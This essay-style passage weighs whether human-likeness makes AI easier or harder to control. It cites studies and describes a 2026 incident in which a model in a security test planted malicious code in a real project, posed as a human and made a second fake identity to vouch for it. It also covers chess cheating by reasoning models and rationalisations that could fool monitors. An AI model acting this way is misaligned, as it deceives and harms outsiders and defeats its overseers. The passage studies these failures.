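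Language models show a similar effect after ordinary training on human ratings. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to win approval and then gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and by 18 points for programming tasks. People with more time would presumably have caught more errors, but overseers are often short of time.

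Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a programming mistake can do more harm in a system that knows a lot about people than in one that only solves puzzles. Their example is a reversed sign, which would make a system pursue the opposite of what its designers intended. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe such an accident at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text from a language model. A bug reversed the reward overnight, and by the time the researchers woke up the model was producing only sexually explicit text. It could produce what people disliked so accurately only because it had learned from their ratings what that was.

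A system that can already predict people needs only a small change to manipulate them. Such a system might estimate the chance that an engineer will approve a design after reading a particular message. To manipulate her, it would run the same estimate on many messages and send the one most likely to get her approval. This is what Kumar and Garrabrant mean when they say that modelling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space".

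They also raise two concerns that are more speculative. If an AI cares about what people value, a blackmailer could influence it by threatening those things. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

### Why human models are hard to avoid

The most obvious objection to leaving out a human model is that the system would be much less useful. Each yes-or-no fact about what people want can halve the number of suitable designs, so 20 such facts could narrow a million transport plans down to about one. Many of those facts concern people's habits, such as how far an 80-year-old man will walk to a bus stop or whether commuters will accept two changes. A system that knew all this would have a human model, even if nobody had meant to build one.

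Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this difficulty, noting that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them. They suggest that theorem proving and the precise manufacture of materials could work without human models, but someone would still have to turn the theorems and materials into things people want.

A system also learns about people from oversight. If an overseer corrects a system whenever its reasoning looks wrong to her, her corrections show what she notices and misses. To withhold this information, developers would have to supervise the system's reasoning less, and they might then fail to notice that it had learned to reason badly. Nobody has measured which of these risks is larger.

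The third difficulty has grown since 2019. Kumar and Garrabrant thought that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop a human model than one trained on human text and video. The leading developers chose human text, and a company that stopped using it now would fall behind unless its competitors all agreed to stop too.

These objections show that avoiding human models would mean giving up a lot, but not that inspectors can trust a system that has studied them. The city's developers could regain some independence with a check that doesn't rely on anyone's impression, such as simulating a million journeys and measuring how long they take. Arguments for the design wouldn't change the measured times. The system might still exploit a mistake in the simulation, as happened with Feldt's aircraft brakes, but the developers could correct that mistake more easily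 than their own judgement. Developers can also use the most capable systems for physics and engineering rather than sales.

### Two ways to win at chess

Chess offers a small comparison between language models, which know about people, and Stockfish, which doesn't. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a chess engine, and some of them tampered with the game instead of playing it out. Some did this without encouragement, others only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

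An owner can trust Stockfish, but not the language models, to play chess unsupervised, even though the language models are more humanlike in most respects. They learned from human writing, can discuss an opening in English, and can describe what cheating is.

The comparison isn't a fair test of human-likeness, though, because the systems also differed in what actions they could take and how they were given the rules. The language models could run commands on the computer that held the game, while Stockfish can only output a move. Stockfish had the rules of chess built in, while the researchers told the language models to win and left them to infer that only legal moves counted. If someone added "rewrite the position" to the moves Stockfish could consider, it would choose that option whenever the resulting position scored best, without needing any knowledge of people.

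A human player told to win would normally understand that winning by cheating doesn't count. The language models had probably read enough about chess to understand this too. Like o3 in METR's tests, they could know what a user wanted and still not do it.

### Fake accounts in a security test

The Claude model that attacked a real software project in July 2026 made more use of its knowledge of people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well the model, Claude Mythos 5, could break into computer systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real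 people or organisations.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the route the test's designers had intended. Mythos 5 first tried approaches within the rules, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and concluded that it could get in by planting malicious code there for the machine to download. It chose a project belonging to human developers who had nothing to do with the test.

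Mythos 5 opened an account, submitted the malicious change and, posing as a human user, e-mailed the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. An outside developer ran some of Mythos 5's other code in isolation and warned the maintainers that this code was malicious. Mythos 5 then created a second identity, which it used to write to the maintainers vouching for the change and to praise it in the public discussion. A maintainer rejected the change, but Mythos 5 kept arguing for it until reaching the test's limit on text.

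UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" and said it had not seen a model use this kind of deception on real people before.

This is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant feared. A second account is useful only because people trust a proposal more when somebody else supports it, and a system with no model of people would have no reason to create one. The tactic was also familiar, since swindlers have used accomplices in the crowd for centuries, and that may have made it easier for the maintainers to resist.

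The human model put people at risk only in combination with other factors. Mythos 5 could reach the maintainers because AISI had left the internet connection on. The faulty instructions also made it very difficult, if not impossible, to succeed within the rules. Anthropic says its normal safeguards would have flagged the attack immediately.

### What the replays found

Both organisations investigated by restarting Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run, with simulated responses in place of the real internet. In Anthropic's replays from early points, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. When the researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might be harmed, the figure fell to 13%. Once the attack had begun, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% after edits showed that the developers were real. Anthropic suggests that "momentum" had built up.

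*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which AISI restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its work so far, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that the attack was out of bounds and would harm someone. But with all 16 it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

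Anthropic's edits may have worked better because they came earlier, before the model had built a plan around the maintainer. The two teams also changed different parts of the record, so timing may not fully explain the difference. Either way, the gap between the model's answers and its actions is a serious problem for an overseer, who could ask whether an attack would be wrong, get the right answer, and learn very little about whether the model was about to attack.

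Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming the maintainer was part of the simulation. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent, though plenty of human programmers keep such files. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. They consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", psychologists' term for people reasoning towards what they want to believe.

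A model that rationalises an attack, as people rationalise their own bad decisions, is harder to oversee. A monitor that reads its reasoning may find a calm explanation of why nobody will get hurt, and let the attack continue. The resemblance to people could still be superficial. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing tasks, but they lacked the information about the training needed to confirm this.

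Other models behaved similarly, though mostly less often. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% or fewer. These four included Anthropic's newer models, but those were also much more likely to recognise that researchers were testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs, so it is unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated.

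A system can also use its model of humans to recognise alignment tests, since this takes some knowledge of what their designers hope to learn.

### Motives that people recognise

Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 was most likely trying to complete its assigned task. That fits Carlsmith's observation, made before the incident, that AI systems had so far misbehaved mostly for reasons people can recognise. He mentions models that try to finish a task, try to survive, or slip from one recognisable character into another. In four other incidents that Anthropic reviewed, Claude models had been told they were in a simulation, but a mistake had connected them to the open internet. These models also kept working on their assigned exercises.

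A recognisable motive makes misconduct easier to anticipate. Someone who knows that an agent is strongly motivated to finish its task can guess that it will look for forbidden methods when the permitted ones fail, and could test it on tasks that have no permitted solution. The ordinary motive did not make the maintainer any safer, but recognising it might make the designers of the next test safer.

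This evidence is somewhat biased, because people are better at noticing misconduct they understand. An agent that lied to its user to finish a report would attract attention, but people might never notice that an agent had a strange preference for file names with an even number of letters. That preference would be harmless, but overseers could overlook a dangerous one in the same way.

### Sorting pictures as people do

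Human-likeness more clearly helps control when it concerns how a system categorizes things than when it concerns what the system knows about its overseers. One standard image network represented pictures of lizards as similar to pictures of some plants and fruits because they shared colours, textures or backgrounds. A person shown a lizard, a fish and a lettuce would normally pick the lettuce as the odd one out.

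Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, trained networks to sort pictures more as people do. They started with 4.7 million judgements from 12,340 people, who were shown three pictures at a time and chose the odd one out. They adjusted one network, the teacher, until it predicted these choices well. In a test it matched 61.7% of them, and the best possible score was about 66.7% because people disagreed with each other. The researchers then used the teacher to pick the odd one out in ten million new sets of three pictures, and trained other networks on its answers.

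To measure the effect of the extra training, the researchers collected new human judgements about broad categories, such as animals and plants. Before the training, the networks matched the majority's choice 36% to 57% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Afterwards they matched it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than people agreed with one another (62%). Two Google models that handle text and images, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did about as well as the better networks had before the extra training, so learning from human language had not been enough to give them this structure.

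The retrained networks also coped better with new conditions. When four networks had to learn each category from a single example, across ten sets of images, retraining raised accuracy in 32 of the 40 cases. All the networks improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points, on natural photographs that often mislead machines but not people. They also improved when the test pictures came from different subgroups than the training pictures, for instance when a network that had learned from some kinds of dog had to recognise others.

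After the extra training, the networks' uncertainty also tracked human difficulty more closely, which could matter for supervision. People take longer over pictures they find hard, and for broad categories the correlation between a network's uncertainty and people's response times rose from between about −0.01 and 0.18 to between 0.48 and 0.51. A supervisor who can check only some of a network's decisions might choose the pictures she finds difficult herself. With the original networks, this would have been an almost useless way to find the pictures they were uncertain about.

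Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't test whether supervisors caught more errors, so the benefit to control is an inference. They also warn that a perfect match with people may not be desirable, because human judgement is flawed. If doctors tend to overlook an early sign of a disease, a network trained to interpret scans as they do could overlook it too. Its errors would be familiar to the doctors checking its work, but they would tend to make the same ones.

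### Learning from very like and very unlike teachers

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, give a mathematical reason why human-likeness should help a machine learn from people. They imagine a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist demonstrate a reaction. Both know the materials well, but the alchemist would learn little from a few examples because he groups substances very differently from the chemist.

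In their model, a teacher describes an unfamiliar object through comparisons, such as "it is more like a cat than a bus". Suppose the student would answer a share e of such comparisons differently from the teacher. Each comparison then gives the student this many bits of useful information:

C = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If the teacher and student always agree, C is 1. If they disagree on a tenth of comparisons, C is about 0.53, so the student needs nearly twice as many comparisons. If they disagree on half, C is 0, and the student learns nothing from any number of comparisons. If they disagree on nine tenths, C is about 0.53 again, because a student who knows that the teacher's answers are usually the opposite of his own can reverse them.

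The theory predicts that very humanlike and very unhumanlike systems will learn well from a few examples, and those in between will do worse. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image networks with more than 425,000 judgements from 1,200 people, and found this U-shaped pattern. The humanlike networks also did better on misleading photographs, and on sketches and paintings of objects they had learned from photographs. The researchers allowed for differences in the networks' ordinary accuracy, and conclude that human-likeness is often enough to produce these benefits but isn't necessary for them.

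In the theory, a student whose sense of similarity is unrelated to the teacher's will disagree with the teacher about half the time, which is the worst case. A student at the far end of the curve benefits from being unlike the teacher only if it differs consistently and knows that it does. Many alien minds would presumably differ from people in ways that don't meet these conditions.

The comparison of 491 networks also can't show that human-likeness caused the benefits, because the networks differed in many other ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues provide better evidence because they tested the same networks before and after making them more humanlike.

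Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) extended the idea from pictures to values in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*. Their agents repeatedly chose among actions described in words and were rewarded according to people's ratings of the actions they chose. Agents chose fewer bad actions while learning, and made better guesses about new actions, when their judgments of which actions were similar were closer to people's. The pattern held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

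A small example shows why. Suppose an agent knows that people gave 5 out of 100 to telling a patient that a dangerous pill is harmless, and 75 to telling a buyer that a car has four seats. It now considers telling a buyer that a car with a cracked axle is safe. If it estimates the rating from similar actions, it can calculate:

expected rating = similarity to the pill × 5 + similarity to the seats × 75

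A humanlike agent might set the similarities at 0.9 and 0.1, because both the pill and the axle involve a dangerous lie. It would then expect a rating of 12, so it would keep quiet. An agent that pays more attention to the word "car" might set them at 0.2 and 0.8. It would expect a rating of 61, so it would tell the lie, and the buyer would drive away in the car.

The first agent needs fewer harmful mistakes to learn what people object to. It is also close to having the kind of human model that worries Kumar and Garrabrant, because knowing which lies people would condemn could help it either avoid those lies or hide them. These experiments could not reveal that danger, since the agents could only choose from a list and could not influence the people who rated it.

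### Controlling people and controlling software

Societies have long experience of controlling humanlike minds. A shop owner relies on a cashier's conscience, her wages and her wish to stay out of prison to keep her from stealing. These work reasonably well on most people, partly because each person has only one body and one reputation to lose. The owner has to rely on them because he can't look inside her brain, copy her, or rerun last Tuesday with the camera off to see whether she would take £20 from the till.

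In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that developers have much better tools for controlling AI than anyone has for controlling people. Developers can read and change every number in a network, copy it, return it to an earlier state and test it in as many invented situations as they like. Training also adjusts the whole network directly. Belrose and Pope argue that the brain's reward system is much cruder, yet still reliably gives people empathy for their friends and a wish to protect their children. They put the chance that AI will take over at about 1%.

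The investigation of Mythos 5 supports part of this. Investigators could return the model to the moment before its attack and change one fact at a time, but adding 16 facts did not stop it from attacking. They could also read all its weights, but they could not learn from them why it attacked. They learned its reasons mainly from what it wrote.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might come to work like the brain, makes a similar objection in his reply to the essay, *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He argues that access to a network's numbers is valuable but is not the same as understanding them. He also doubts that human decency is an encouraging precedent, because it depends on innate drives that nobody yet knows how to program, and because some people grow up without much compassion even in kind families. Future AI may also learn differently from today's language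 models, and the good behaviour of today's models would then be weak evidence of how it will behave. Even if control were technically easy, Byrnes expects that some people would build AI without bothering to control it.

The advantages that Belrose and Pope describe come from the system being software, so they would apply to a humanlike program too. Developers could copy and rerun the ambitious politician from the earlier example as easily as Mythos 5, but they might have moral objections to doing so. If the copy could suffer, it would be hard to justify frightening it a thousand times to see what it did, or deleting it afterwards. An overseer can test a less humanlike system more freely, provided she has good reason to think it can't suffer.

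Comparing AI with people may also lead us to expect dangers that an AI doesn't pose. Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that even the abstract idea of a rational agent with goals treats intelligence as if it belonged to a single humanlike actor. Animals combine intelligence with a drive to survive because evolution selected whole animals for surviving and reproducing. Developers can instead build very capable systems for particular tasks, and use many of them together without creating one agent with its own plans.

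Drexler's proposal doesn't remove the reasons to build general agents, which companies want because they can finish long jobs alone. Dangerous behaviour also doesn't require an animal's drives, since an unfinished task seems to have been enough for Mythos 5. But his point does weaken the link between knowing about people and wanting to manipulate them. His example is a translation service, which needs broad knowledge of the world to translate well, including what embarrasses people and how they make a threat sound polite. As long as its only task is to translate the sentence in front of it, it needs that knowledge only to find the right words. If its owner began to reward it for every contract its customers signed, the same knowledge would help it soften an awkward clause.
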